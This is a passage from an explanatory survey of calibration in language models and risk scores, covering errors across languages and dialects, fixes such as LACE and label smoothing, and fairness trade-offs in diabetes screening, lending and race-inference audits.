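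The reported ECE and Brier scores are inconsistent for other models too. A Brier score cannot be lower than the square of the ECE computed from the same confidence scores. Mistral's reported ECE in Hindi is 39.8 points, so its Brier score should be at least 0.158, but the reported score is 0.062. Some of the ECE and Brier figures therefore appear to have been computed from different confidence scores, and the size of the fivefold difference between English and other languages for LLaMA3 is not reliable.

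Part of the confusion may come from how the probabilities were calculated. Zhou and colleagues define confidence in one place as the highest probability among the four answer letters, scaled so that the four add up to 100%. That figure can't be below 25%, but mean confidence for Japanese and Chinese is. Elsewhere they compute probabilities over the model's whole vocabulary, so some of the probability goes to tokens that aren't answer letters. This would lower confidence even when one letter was far more likely than the others. It would also explain why Mistral got only one of 1,000 Bengali questions right, when guessing among four letters would get about 250, since its most likely token was probably seldom an answer letter.

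Zhou and colleagues also scored LLaMA3 in two other ways, on 200 questions in each of 14 languages. When they compared the probabilities of each option's full text, the ECE was 20 points in English and 27 in the other languages. These confidences are scaled over four options, so they average at least 25%. Accuracy outside English was 31%, so net underconfidence was at most 6 points, and at least 10 of the 27 points must be overconfidence. When the model wrote its answer freely, the ECE was 7 points in English and 12 in the other languages. With so few questions, chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of roughly 6 to 8 points. English did better under both methods, but by 5 to 7 points instead of 18.

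### Generated answers are overconfident

The direction of the calibration error is clear when the model works out its own answer. Zhou and colleagues tested LLaMA3 on 250 school mathematics problems in each of eight languages and measured its confidence by token probability. The fourth column shows mean confidence, estimated as accuracy plus ECE, as for GPT-4o mini on MMLU-Pro.

| Language | Accuracy | ECE, token probability (points) | Implied mean confidence | ECE when asked if the answer is correct (points) |
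|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 65.6% | 18.9 | 84.5% | 11.0 |
| Spanish | 56.4% | 27.8 | 84.2% | 13.0 |
| German | 51.6% | 32.5 | 84.1% | 10.9 |
| Thai | 36.4% | 48.4 | 84.8% | 12.2 |
| Bengali | 14.0% | 73.3 | 87.3% | 12.2 |

Accuracy fell by 52 points from English to Bengali, while confidence stayed at about 85%. On short factual questions in seven languages, implied confidence also varied little, from 64% to 69%, while accuracy ranged from 18% to 52%. Token probability reflects how predictable an answer's text is, and a wrong calculation in fluent Bengali can be as predictable as a right one in English.

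The confidence in the last column is the probability the model gave to "True" when a separate prompt, written in English, asked whether its proposed answer was correct. Zhou and colleagues treat the similar ECE in every language as an artifact because, they argue, the English wording determines the probability whatever the language of the problem. That can't be the whole explanation. Mean confidence always lies within one ECE of accuracy, so it was at least 54.6% in English and at most 26.2% in Bengali. This drop of at least 28 points makes it the measure that followed accuracy best.

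Stated confidence can also be too low outside English. *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment* (2026) reports that models gave lower confidence when rating how hard non-English texts are to read. On one set of texts, accuracy was higher in French (95%) than in English (89%), yet confidence was higher in English.

### The same questions in fourteen languages

The best evidence on direction comes from Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*. They tested 25 decision models, which are language models fine-tuned to return a probability for each option of a question. Software often acts on these probabilities directly, for example by accepting an answer only if its confidence is above a threshold. They compared each of 13 languages with English on the same items, about 25,600 in all. The last column of the table applies a threshold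 at which 95% of the accepted English answers were right.

| Language | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in confidence (points) | Growth in signed gap (points) | Accuracy of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | +2.7 | 90.0% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | +3.5 | 90.6% |
| Thai | −5.0 | −2.4 | +2.7 | 91.8% |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | +2.3 | 92.4% |
| Chinese | −2.2 | −1.0 | +1.2 | 93.1% |
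| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | +0.8 | 93.6% |
| Malay | −1.6 | −1.3 | +0.3 | 93.8% |
| Average of all 13 | −3.5 | −1.8 | +1.6 | 92.6% |

The models were nearly calibrated in English, with a signed gap of +0.4 points, but became more overconfident in 301 of the 325 combinations of model and language. Confidence fell about half as much as accuracy, a pattern that resembles the hard-easy effect. Errors were larger than average on some tasks. The signed gap grew by 11.6 points on safety questions in Swahili and by 8.4 on knowledge questions in Tamil, but it hardly changed on reasoning questions.

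The loss in accuracy depended on the language and on the pretrained model developers started from. In Tamil, the eight models built on Alibaba's Qwen3.8 lost 15 points of accuracy on average, compared with 4 for those built on Google's Gemma 4. The signed gap grew by 5.3 points for the Qwen-based models and 1.5 for the Gemma-based ones.

Du and colleagues tested models on the same questions translated by a person and by a language model. The models scored higher on the language model's translations in all 23 comparisons. On Belebele, average accuracy was 94.1% with human translations, 97.7% with machine translations and 98.8% in English. This may be because machine translations stay closer to the English wording, which these models handle best. Audits that use machine translation will therefore make calibration outside English look better than it is.

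### Confidence from earlier layers

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates a list of numbers representing the text so far. After the last layer, the model multiplies this list by a matrix $W$ to get a score for each possible token. Zhou and colleagues applied the same matrix to earlier layers. If $h_\ell$ is the list at layer $\ell$, the probabilities at that layer are

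$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}(W h_\ell),$$

where softmax is the conversion of scores into probabilities. The answer is still the one the last layer produces, but the confidence is the probability that layer $\ell$ gives to that answer.

In English, calibration improved steadily with depth and was best at the last layer, while in most other languages it was best a few layers earlier. In LLaMA3, which has 32 layers, switching from the last layer to layer 29 lowered the ECE by more than 13 points in German and more than 16 in Hindi. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the middle layers represent meaning in a form shared between languages, and that training mostly on English then shapes the last layers toward English. This explanation fits the pattern, but they did not test it by changing the training.

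Their correction, called LACE, works as follows.

1. Collect marked answers in each language (1,000 per language in the main experiments).
2. Find the layers with a lower ECE than the last layer in that language.
3. Average the probabilities from those layers.
4. If desired, apply temperature scaling or isotonic regression, fitted separately for each language.

On new MMLU questions, LACE without the fourth step lowered LLaMA3's ECE from 22 points to 6. The comparison with ordinary recalibration methods favors LACE, because those methods had to use one correction for all languages. LACE also raised the chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one, from 64% to 73% in LLaMA3 and from 65% to 79% in a 70-billion-parameter version. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression can't produce such gains within a language, because they leave the order of the answers almost unchanged.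 The gains show that the earlier layers contain extra information, at least in LLaMA3. In Aya, the chance of a right answer having higher confidence than a wrong one stayed at 68%, so LACE mainly corrected the scale of Aya's confidence.

The benefit was smaller for generated answers. On new mathematics problems, LACE lowered the ECE outside English from 38 points to 19 but raised it in English from 15 to 18. On the short factual questions, it lowered the ECE outside English only from 26 to 21. LACE also needs access to a model's internal layers, which companies that sell models through an API don't normally provide.

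### Instruction tuning and label smoothing

Developers usually turn a pretrained model into an assistant by instruction tuning, which trains it further on examples of instructions and good responses. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, studied how this affects calibration in languages missing from the examples. They tuned three small open models and tested them on two benchmarks, one in 29 languages and the other in 42, each with the same questions in every language.

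In Yoruba, which was not in the tuning data, confidence rose but accuracy didn't change. The table shows averages over the 42 languages, with models tuned with label smoothing in the last column. Ordinary training pushes the probability of the correct next token toward 100%. Label smoothing at a rate of 0.1 instead spreads 10% of the target probability evenly over all tokens, which discourages extreme probabilities.

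| Model | Tuning data | Accuracy before and after | ECE before (points) | ECE after (points) | ECE after, with smoothing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | OpenHermes | 32.6% → 37.2% | 5.1 | 31.7 | 4.4 |
| Gemma2-2B | Tulu3 | 32.6% → 35.9% | 5.1 | 18.5 | 4.3 |
| Mistral-7B | OpenHermes | 35.4% → 37.2% | 4.1 | 5.3 | 4.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Tulu3 | 35.4% → 39.1% | 4.1 | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | OpenHermes | 43.1% → 43.9% | 2.3 | 7.1 | 3.2 |
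| Llama-3.1-8B | Tulu3 | 43.1% → 44.0% | 2.3 | 7.3 | 3.8 |

Tuning raised the ECE every time, and smoothing removed most of the increase with almost no loss of accuracy. The increase was largest for Gemma, the smallest model. Tuning was less consistently harmful on the other benchmark, which has up to ten options per question. It lowered Mistral's ECE there from 15.0 points to about 13, and smoothing sometimes helped by less than a point.

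Du and colleagues found that label smoothing did not help their decision models. The signed gap grew by 1.8 points from English to other languages with smoothing and by 1.1 points without it. This is compatible with the result from Huang and colleagues, who measured calibration error within each language, which smoothing can reduce by lowering confidence everywhere. Du and colleagues measured how closely confidence follows accuracy when accuracy falls, which a uniform reduction in confidence does not improve.

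### Who gets the larger model

Some services save money by letting a small model answer first and passing the question to a larger one only if the small model's confidence is low. Calibration across languages then affects which users get the better model.

Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, simulated passing questions from a small model to a large one, using three pairs of models and questions in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. They ranked all the questions by the difference in probability between the small model's first and second choices, then passed on the half with the smallest differences. The share passed on varied by up to 30 percentage points between languages. On average, 44% of English questions were passed on, compared with 51% to 53% for the other languages.

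English speakers therefore got the larger model less often, and their accuracy was 1.4 points lower than if the service had passed on half of the questions in each language. Accuracy in the other three languages was 0.3 to 0.6 points higher than with equal shares. Equal shares changed overall accuracy very little in most of the nine settings. Unequal shares don't by themselves show miscalibration, because a well-calibrated system should pass on more questions in languages where the small model makes more mistakes. Hossen and colleagues did not report signed gaps, so their results don't show whether the shares matched how often the small model was wrong in each language.

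When Du and colleagues applied the threshold chosen for English to Tamil, the models accepted 80% of their answers and flagged 20% for a second opinion. Of the accepted answers, 10% were wrong, twice the intended rate. To keep errors to 5%, the models would have had to flag 40%. Setting a separate threshold for each language mostly solves this. With 200 marked answers per language, accuracy on new accepted answers was 94.7%, close to the 95% target.

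On some tasks, no confidence threshold helps. Hossen and colleagues also tested the small models on hard knowledge and reasoning questions, where the models' confidence was almost useless for finding errors that the large model could fix. Even among the most confident fifth of answers, 63% to 86% were wrong.

### Dialects

Very few studies have measured calibration on dialects. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, tested Jev, a commercial decision model from TypeSafe, on 18 text-labeling tasks, including identifying features of Indian English in 266 passages. They predicted in advance that Jev would be worse calibrated on the Indian English task than on similar ones, because such text is probably rare in its training data.

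Jev's ECE was instead lower on the dialect task, at 6.3 points, compared with a median of 15.7 on seven other tasks with short texts. With 266 answers in 15 bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would typically have an ECE of about 5 to 8 points, so the result gives no sign of miscalibration. But it is weak evidence about calibration for people who write in Indian English, because the task asks about a dialect and differs from the other tasks in much more than the dialect of the text. Ibrahim and Zaki warn that one test on one dialect can't establish fairness.

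Most research on dialects concerns accuracy or prejudice rather than calibration. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) compares benchmark questions in standard American English with versions in other dialects. Among questions that models answered correctly in the standard version, accuracy on MMLU was 7 to 20 points lower in Singaporean and African American English. Selecting questions this way exaggerates the drop, because some of the original answers were lucky guesses, but accuracy was also lower across all the questions. The study did not measure confidence, so it can't show whether overconfidence rose.

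In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in standard English. The models rated the African American English versions as less intelligent and less polite, and the difference was larger when they rated both versions together. These ratings show prejudice, but they can't be scored for calibration because they have no right answers.

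*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) bears more directly on confidence because it measures the probabilities that models give to text. Six open models gave a higher probability to a continuation in standard English than to one with the same meaning in African American English, even after a passage written in African American English. If the same holds for answers, a correct answer phrased in African American English would get a lower token probability than the same answer in standard English. Testing this would require the design that Du and colleagues used for languages, with the same questions and marked answers in both dialects.

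## Audits of predictions about people

The audits by subject and language compared a model's confidence with the accuracy of its own answers. Models also estimate probabilities about people, such as the chance that a patient has diabetes or that a borrower will default. For these predictions, the signed gap is the mean predicted risk minus the share of people for whom the outcome occurs, instead of mean confidence minus accuracy. A positive gap means that the model overestimates the risk on average. Patients and borrowers may never see the score behind a decision about them, so they may be unable to check it as a reader can check a doubtful answer.

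### The same estimate, different risks

Screening for diabetes costs money and time, so medical guidance recommends it only for people whose risk is above about 1.5%. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2023) estimated this risk from age and body mass index (BMI), using survey data on about 18,000 American adults. Among people with an estimated risk of 1%, about 1% had diabetes, so the model was calibrated overall at that level. But about 2% of Asian patients with that estimate had the disease. Among White patients with an estimated risk of 2%, just under 1.5% had it.

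Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, describe two imaginary patients who would each get the wrong advice.

| Patient | Estimated risk, ignoring race | Actual rate among similar patients | Advice based on the estimate | Better advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian, aged 30, BMI 21.5 | 1.15% | Nearly 2% | No screening | Screening |
| White, aged 40, BMI 20.5 | 1.9% | 1.3% | Screening | No screening |

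When Coots and colleagues added race and ethnicity to the model, its estimates roughly matched the actual rates in every group. Adding family history, income, health insurance and several other features instead of race and ethnicity did not remove the errors.

Overall calibration reveals little about small groups. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) tested diabetes models on records of 477,558 patients, of whom 94% were White and 2.1% Asian. One model underestimated the risk for Asian and Black patients. Underestimating Asian patients' risk by one percentage point would change the gap between average predicted and actual risk across all patients by only 0.02 points. Even "Asian" may be too broad a group. Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023), in *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, point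 out that American health records typically list both Indian and Chinese patients as Asian. In data from 418,000 emergency visits, they found that the usual categories hid differences in how well risk scores performed among 26 finer groups.

A large calibration error can do little harm. Coots and colleagues value an early diagnosis at 70 times the cost of a screening, so screening a patient with risk $r$ gives an average net benefit of $70r - 1$ times that cost. If a screening costs $100, the Asian patient in the table loses about $40 by not being screened, and the White patient loses about $9 by being screened. Most patients are further from the screening threshold, and 84% of Asian and 93% of White patients get the same advice whether or not the model uses race. Averaged over all patients in each group, using race is worth about $8 per Asian patient, $1.60 per White patient and almost nothing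 per Black or Hispanic patient.

The stakes are low only when the threshold is set where the costs and benefits of screening balance. If budgets allowed screening only for the riskiest half of Americans, the threshold would rise to about 6%, and a wrong estimate would harm people near it much more. Coots and colleagues calculate that using race would then help minority patients about ten times as much.

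### Calibrated for the wrong outcome

A score can be calibrated in every group and still mislead if it predicts the wrong thing. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues examined one of the commercial algorithms that American health systems use to choose patients for care-management programs, which give extra help to people with complex health needs. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the algorithm's score was approximately calibrated for medical costs across racial groups. But Black patients incurred lower costs than equally ill White patients, so the score understated how ill Black patients were, and an audit that compared the score with costs could not have found this.

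Modenesi and colleagues converted the score into a prediction of chronic illness and audited it again on public synthetic data from that study. They detected no error overall, but the score underestimated illness in the sickest third of patient-years and overestimated it in the rest.

Black patients were overrepresented in the sickest third, so the score would underestimate their illness more often even if it made the same error for everyone in that third. But a gap between Black and White patients also remained within it. Modenesi and colleagues argue that these two sources of a racial gap call for different responses, and that comparing group averages can't distinguish them. For example, raising the scores of the sickest patients would address the shared error but leave the gap between equally sick Black and White patients. Because the data are synthetic, the pattern is better evidence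 of how such errors can go unnoticed than of how large they are among real patients.

### Why fairness criteria conflict

A score that is calibrated for the right outcome can still produce more errors in one group than in another. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending, wrongly flagged Black defendants as high-risk more often than White ones. Its developers replied that a flag was equally likely to be right for both groups. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes this dispute and two mathematical results that explain how both sides could be correct.

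Chouldechova's 2017 result concerns decisions about whether to flag people. Let $p$ be a group's base rate, the share of its members who have the outcome. Precision is the share of flagged people who have the outcome. The miss rate is the share of people with the outcome who were not flagged, and the false-positive rate is the share of people without the outcome who were flagged. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each have a precision of 70% and a miss rate of 30%.

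| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome occurs | 300 | 500 |
| Correctly flagged | 210 | 350 |
| Missed | 90 | 150 |
| Wrongly flagged | 90 | 150 |
| Outcome does not occur | 700 | 500 |
| False-positive rate | 12.9% | 30.0% |

The base rates are 30% and 50%. In each group, the 70% precision means that three people are wrongly flagged for every seven correctly flagged. Group B has more correct flags, so it also has more wrong ones, and it has fewer people without the outcome to spread them over. In general,

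$$\text{false-positive rate} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}\cdot(1-\text{miss rate}).$$

If precision and the miss rate are the same in both groups, the false-positive rates can be equal only if the base rates are also equal or precision is 100%, which makes both false-positive rates zero. Lowering group B's false-positive rate to 12.9% without missing more people would raise its precision to 84%, so a flag would be more likely to be correct in group B than in group A.

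Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for the scores themselves, before anyone chooses a threshold. They asked for calibration in each group and for two kinds of balance. People for whom the outcome occurs should have the same average score $a$ in both groups, and people for whom it does not should have the same average score $b$. Since a calibrated group's average score equals its base rate,

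$$pa + (1-p)b = p, \quad\text{so}\quad \frac{b}{1-a} = \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If $a$ and $b$ are the same in both groups, so is the left side of the second equation, and the base rates must be equal. For example, if $a$ is 60%, $b$ has to be 17% in a group with a base rate of 30% and 40% in a group with a base rate of 50%. The only exception is perfect prediction, with $a = 1$ and $b = 0$.

Corbett-Davies and Goel don't see this as a painful trade-off, because they think equal error rates are a poor goal. When risk is distributed differently in two groups, a single threshold gives them different error rates even if everyone's risk is known exactly. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues illustrate this with diabetes. If doctors screened everyone whose risk is above 1.5%, they would miss 1.7% of White patients with diabetes and less than 0.1% of Asian patients with it. With thresholds of 0.9% for White patients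 and 2.5% for Asian patients, they would miss 0.7% of those with diabetes in both groups. But the lower threshold would subject low-risk White patients to pointless tests, and the higher one would deny useful tests to Asian patients with a 2% risk.

The argument is strong for diabetes, where most of the benefits and harms of screening fall on the person screened. It is weaker in criminal justice, where a wrongly detained defendant is harmed for the sake of other people's safety, and where the base rates may be distorted. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that Black and White people who commit the same minor drug offense are often arrested at different rates. A score calibrated to predict arrests would then overstate how much more often one group breaks the law.

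### How calibrated scores can hide discrimination

Corbett-Davies and Goel are also skeptical of calibration as a test of fairness. Their definition requires only that people with the same score have the same outcome rate in every group. This is weaker than group calibration, since a score that ranked everyone backwards could satisfy it. But their main example, based on illegal redlining, applies to group calibration too. A bank that wants to avoid lending to minority applicants could base its risk estimates only on the applicant's neighborhood, ignoring income and credit history, and the estimates could still be calibrated for each group.

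Suppose the bank lends to anyone with an estimated risk of default below 10%, and it estimates each applicant's risk as the average for their neighborhood. Two neighborhoods have 1,000 applicants each, with 800 minority applicants in the first and 200 in the second. In the first, half the applicants of each race have a 2% risk and half have a 30% risk, so everyone gets a score of 16% and the bank refuses them all. In the second, 90% of the applicants of each race have a 2% risk and 10% have a 30% risk, so everyone gets a score of 4.8% and a loan. The scores are perfectly calibrated for both racial groups, but the bank turns away 400 of the 580 low-risk minority applicants (69%) and only 100 of the 820 low-risk majority applicants (12%).

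Multicalibration would expose this scheme if its groups included applicants with a steady income and a good credit history. In the first neighborhood, those applicants have a score of 16% but a default rate of 2%, so the bank would have to separate them from the rest. As in the mortgage example of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, this works only if the bank's data include the features that distinguish reliable applicants.

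Multicalibration does not resolve other objections. A score multicalibrated for medical costs would still understate the illness of Black patients in the care-management case. A multicalibrated score is also calibrated in each group, so the result of Kleinberg and colleagues still applies, and the conflict with equal error rates remains. Multicalibration also does not determine where to set the threshold, or whether one group should get a larger share of a scarce benefit.

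Correcting scores separately for each group can conflict with rules against using race or gender, because it requires knowing who belongs to each group. But ignoring gender can cause miscalibration. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that in Broward County, Florida, fewer than 50% of women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men with the same score. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women for this reason.

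### A lender that underestimated Black borrowers' risk

US law forbids lenders to base decisions on race or gender, so their models leave both out. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited a large American online lending platform that automatically approves and prices personal loans. They started with the profits on 79,251 three-year loans made in 2019. If a lender estimates risk accurately and prices loans accordingly, loans to different groups should earn similar returns.

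| Borrowers | Annual return |
|---|---|
| Black | 7.7% |
| White, Hispanic and Asian | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Men | 8.3% |
| Women | 9.1% |

The lower returns suggest that Black borrowers and men got better terms than their risk justified. The lender did not plan this, since it aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, and its average targets for Black borrowers and for men were among the highest. The difference also did not seem to come from some groups shopping around more, since it remained when the researchers estimated what would have happened if everyone had accepted their first offer.

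Miscalibration is a better explanation. The lender withheld its own risk score, so Coots and colleagues trained a substitute on the same features, which excluded race and gender. The substitute was well calibrated for White, Asian and Hispanic borrowers and for men, but clearly underestimated the risk of default for Black borrowers and slightly overestimated it for women. The lender's actual interest rates offer a check on the substitute, because they should rise with the lender's own risk estimate. At any given rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers and women less often than men, as they would if the lender's score had the same errors.

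Adding race and gender to the substitute model calibrated it in every group but hardly improved its ranking of borrowers. The chance that a borrower who defaulted had a higher score than one who repaid was 66.5% without race and gender and 66.7% with them. An auditor who looked only at ranking would have seen no reason to prefer either model. But the better-calibrated model would lower approval rates by 3 percentage points for Black borrowers and raise them by 1.5 points for women. It would also raise average interest rates for Black borrowers by 0.8 points.

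Using applicants' race to correct the miscalibration would be illegal. Coots and colleagues describe a conflict between treating applicants without regard to race and charging equally risky applicants the same. In this case, the correction would hurt a group that fair-lending laws were meant to protect.

The audit can't show whether the lender scored rejected applicants accurately, because nobody knows whether they would have repaid. It also relied on guesses about each borrower's race and gender, since lenders are not allowed to collect this information for such loans.

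### Guessing race from names

Auditors who don't know people's race often estimate it with BISG, which combines how common a surname is in each racial group with the racial makeup of the person's neighborhood. The lending audit weighted each loan by the probabilities from BISG. Some researchers now ask language models to guess race instead. *Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) tested three language models and several conventional tools on 17,998 North Carolina voters who had reported their own race as White, Black, Hispanic or Asian. The table includes pyethnicity, a conventional tool trained on voter records.

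| Tool | Share of voters labeled | Correct among those labeled | Correct among all voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.5% | 89.3% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.7% | 78.6% | 71.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 95.6% | 73.5% | 70.3% |
| pyethnicity | 100% | 78.5% | 78.5% |

Claude Haiku looks best only because it labeled the easier half of the names. On the voters that both tools labeled, pyethnicity was right 90.0% of the time, and on the half of voters it was most confident about, it was right 94.1% of the time. Haiku refused to guess or answered "Unknown" for 75% of Black voters but only 18% of Hispanic voters. Counting its labels would suggest that 10% of the full sample was Black, when the true figure was 25%.

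The models returned only a category, so the study doesn't measure the calibration of their guesses. Calibration would be hard to check for many models because, according to *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), OpenAI's are the only proprietary models that return the token probabilities needed. Tools built for the task often give probabilities. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) compared five methods, including its own new model that reads full names, and found that all were reasonably well calibrated and the new model was the best calibrated.

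Wrong labels also distort comparisons between groups. If a third of the people labeled Black are White, a third of the "Black" average comes from White people, and the difference between the groups shrinks. Pipal and colleagues measured this effect with party registration. In their sample, Black voters were 53 percentage points more likely than White voters to be registered Democrats. Estimates of this gap based on each tool's labels were 36% to 65% too small, and estimates weighted by probabilities, as in the lending audit, were 58% to 81% too small. A method that models race and the outcome together came within about 3 percentage points of the true gap.

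The same dilution probably made the lending audit understate its racial gaps, as Coots and colleagues acknowledge. Missing labels can instead exaggerate a difference. Haiku tended to answer "Unknown" for older Black voters, so the Black voters it labeled were unusually young. Its labels implied an age gap of more than 10 years between White and Black voters, while the true gap was 4.3 years.

### Language models that estimate income

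Census surveys record race, so auditors who use them don't have to guess it. In *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) used American census data to test how well 17 language models predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For each of 160,000 people, they wrote a short description from ten survey answers, including race, and asked the model to choose between "below" and "above" $50,000. The score was the probability of the token for "above" divided by the combined probability of both options' tokens, averaged over both orders of the options.

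Even a well-informed model should not be sure of its answer in this task, because people with the same ten answers have different incomes. A calibrated model must therefore often give a middling score. Most of the models were poorly calibrated. The ECE was between 14 and 63 points, although most models were good at ranking people by income. Base models, which have had no instruction tuning, gave nearly everyone a score around 50%, while the instruction-tuned models often gave scores near 0% or 100%. Asking for the probability as a number usually helped the tuned models, and it cut the ECE of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini from 24 points to 5.

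Cruz and colleagues then drew separate calibration curves for the three largest racial groups. At the same true rate of high income, two instruction-tuned models gave Black people lower scores on average than Asian people, by 17 points for Mixtral 8x22B and 13 points for Yi 34B. With a cutoff of 50% for predicting high income, a Black person might fall well short while an Asian person equally likely to have a high income passed. The other models showed no differences this large, and some base models instead gave Black people scores that were too high compared with other groups.

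Base rates may help explain the reversal. A smaller share of Black Americans than of Asian Americans earns more than $50,000, so a model that gives nearly everyone 50% will overestimate Black people's chances by more than Asian people's. A model that ignored race would tend to err in this direction too, as the diabetes model did when it overestimated the risk for White patients. Mixtral and Yi erred in the opposite direction, which suggests that they gave too much weight to race or features associated with it. Cruz and colleagues did not test this explanation and called for closer analysis.

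All 17 models date from 2024 or earlier. Several audits from 2026 cover newer models, but they test decisions instead of probabilities, so they can't confirm or refute the result. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) compared five models' decisions about people from different demographic groups in 36 planned tests and found no significant differences after correcting for the number of tests. The paper lists the wide margin of error on its main test as a limitation.

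The design of such audits can also hide differences. In *FairFund-Bench* (2026), 14 models divided $10,000 among people who needed money. When the claimants obviously differed by race or gender, the typical model gave them equal shares, and the average difference between racial groups was $36. When the claimants also had different circumstances, which made race less obvious, the typical model split the money equally only 2% of the time, and the average difference rose to $121. An audit of income scores that put two otherwise identical people side by side might find less bias than the census test, which describes one person at a time.

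### Models that play a person

The race, gender or age of a persona can also affect the confidence a model states in its own answers. In the study of high-school, college and expert science questions, Xu and colleagues told models to answer as, for example, a woman, a Hispanic person or someone aged 55 or over. The model estimated how many of ten questions it could answer in that role, and then answered them.

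Accuracy barely changed from one persona to another, so changes in confidence changed the signed gap by about the same amount. Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Sonnet were less confident when answering as women than as men, and less confident as people aged 18–24 or over 55 than as people in between. GPT-4o's confidence was nearly the same for every race, gender and age. All three models were more confident as experts than as laypeople.

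The results for race are harder to interpret because the paper's results section describes Llama as especially underconfident in the Asian persona, while its introduction describes that persona as more confident than the others. Both Llama and Claude were underconfident in every demographic role, but this may have little to do with the personas, since asking for confidence in this way had already made the models underconfident on easy questions. The differences between personas are better evidence of stereotyping than this general underconfidence. They don't show whether the models are worse calibrated for real users of a particular race, gender or age, because the researchers changed the model's role and not the person asking.

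Errors in simulated differences between groups matter to researchers who use models as stand-ins for human subjects. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) had four models simulate patients' scores on a mental-health scale. In the real population, White people score 0.755 points higher than Asian people on average. The simulated difference was 0.403 points for GPT-4o mini, 0.708 for DeepSeek-V3, 1.447 for Gemini 3 Flash and 1.736 for GLM-4.7. Shifting all of a model's simulated scores by the same amount would not correct the difference.

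## Automated searches for miscalibrated groups of inputs

An auditor who compares subjects, languages or races has to choose the groups in advance, and may choose the wrong ones. Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, asked Mistral-7B, an open model, for the birth dates of 5,000 people. They measured confidence by repeating each question and checking how much the answers agreed. Overall, confidence was close to accuracy. Calibration was somewhat better on questions about famous people than on questions about obscure ones. By nationality, it was satisfactory for Americans and French people but very poor for nearly all Indian and Chinese people. An auditor who split the people only by fame would have missed the worst errors, and another miscalibrated group might have no label in the data.

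### Tools that search for high error

Software for finding such groups, or slices, began as a way to debug ordinary prediction models. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) introduced Slice Finder, a tool for data in tables. In one example, a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 had an average loss (a penalty for wrong probabilities) of 0.35. The loss was 0.22 for women, 0.41 for men and 0.56 for people with doctorates.

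Slice Finder builds groups of inputs, called slices, from combinations of feature values, such as "country is Germany and gender is male", and compares each slice's average loss with that of the remaining inputs. It keeps a slice only if the difference is statistically significant and large relative to the spread of individual losses. It gives priority to slices with few conditions, which are easier to understand, and many members, which matter more to fix. It also limits the false alarms that come from testing many slices.

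Slice Finder can stop before it reaches the worst slices. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, made the search exact by giving every slice $S$ a score:

$$\text{score}(S) = \beta\Big(\frac{\bar e_S}{\bar e} - 1\Big) - (1-\beta)\Big(\frac{n}{|S|} - 1\Big)$$

Here $\bar e_S$ is the average error in the slice, $\bar e$ the average error overall, $n$ the number of inputs and $|S|$ the number in the slice. The weight $\beta$ sets how much error matters compared with size. Adding a condition to a slice cannot increase its size or total error, so SliceLine can rule out many combinations without examining them. It reports only slices with positive scores.

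A slice with below-average error never has a positive score. In the even mix of capitals and citations, the overall error rate is 20%. Citations have an error rate of 35%, so their score is positive whenever $\beta$ is above about 0.57. Capitals have an error rate of 5%, so their score is negative for every $\beta$, even though the model's confidence is just as wrong on capitals as on citations. A slice can also have high error and a positive score without being miscalibrated. If the model lowered its confidence on citations to 65%, it would be calibrated on them, but their error rate and score would stay the same.

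Images and free text have no columns to combine. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) instead converts each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar inputs close together. It groups inputs that have similar embeddings and similar errors, then looks for a phrase whose embedding lies near the group. For example, some models that detect collapsed lungs in X-rays had learned to recognize the chest drains that doctors use as treatment, so untreated patients formed a group that the models missed. In 1,235 tests with known groups, Domino found 36% of the groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

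The slices these tools find can also suggest the wrong concept. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) warns that models often don't underperform on the whole concept that a slice seems to represent. If a tool returns 30 badly classified photos of dogs on snow, the model may still do well on most photos of dogs on snow.

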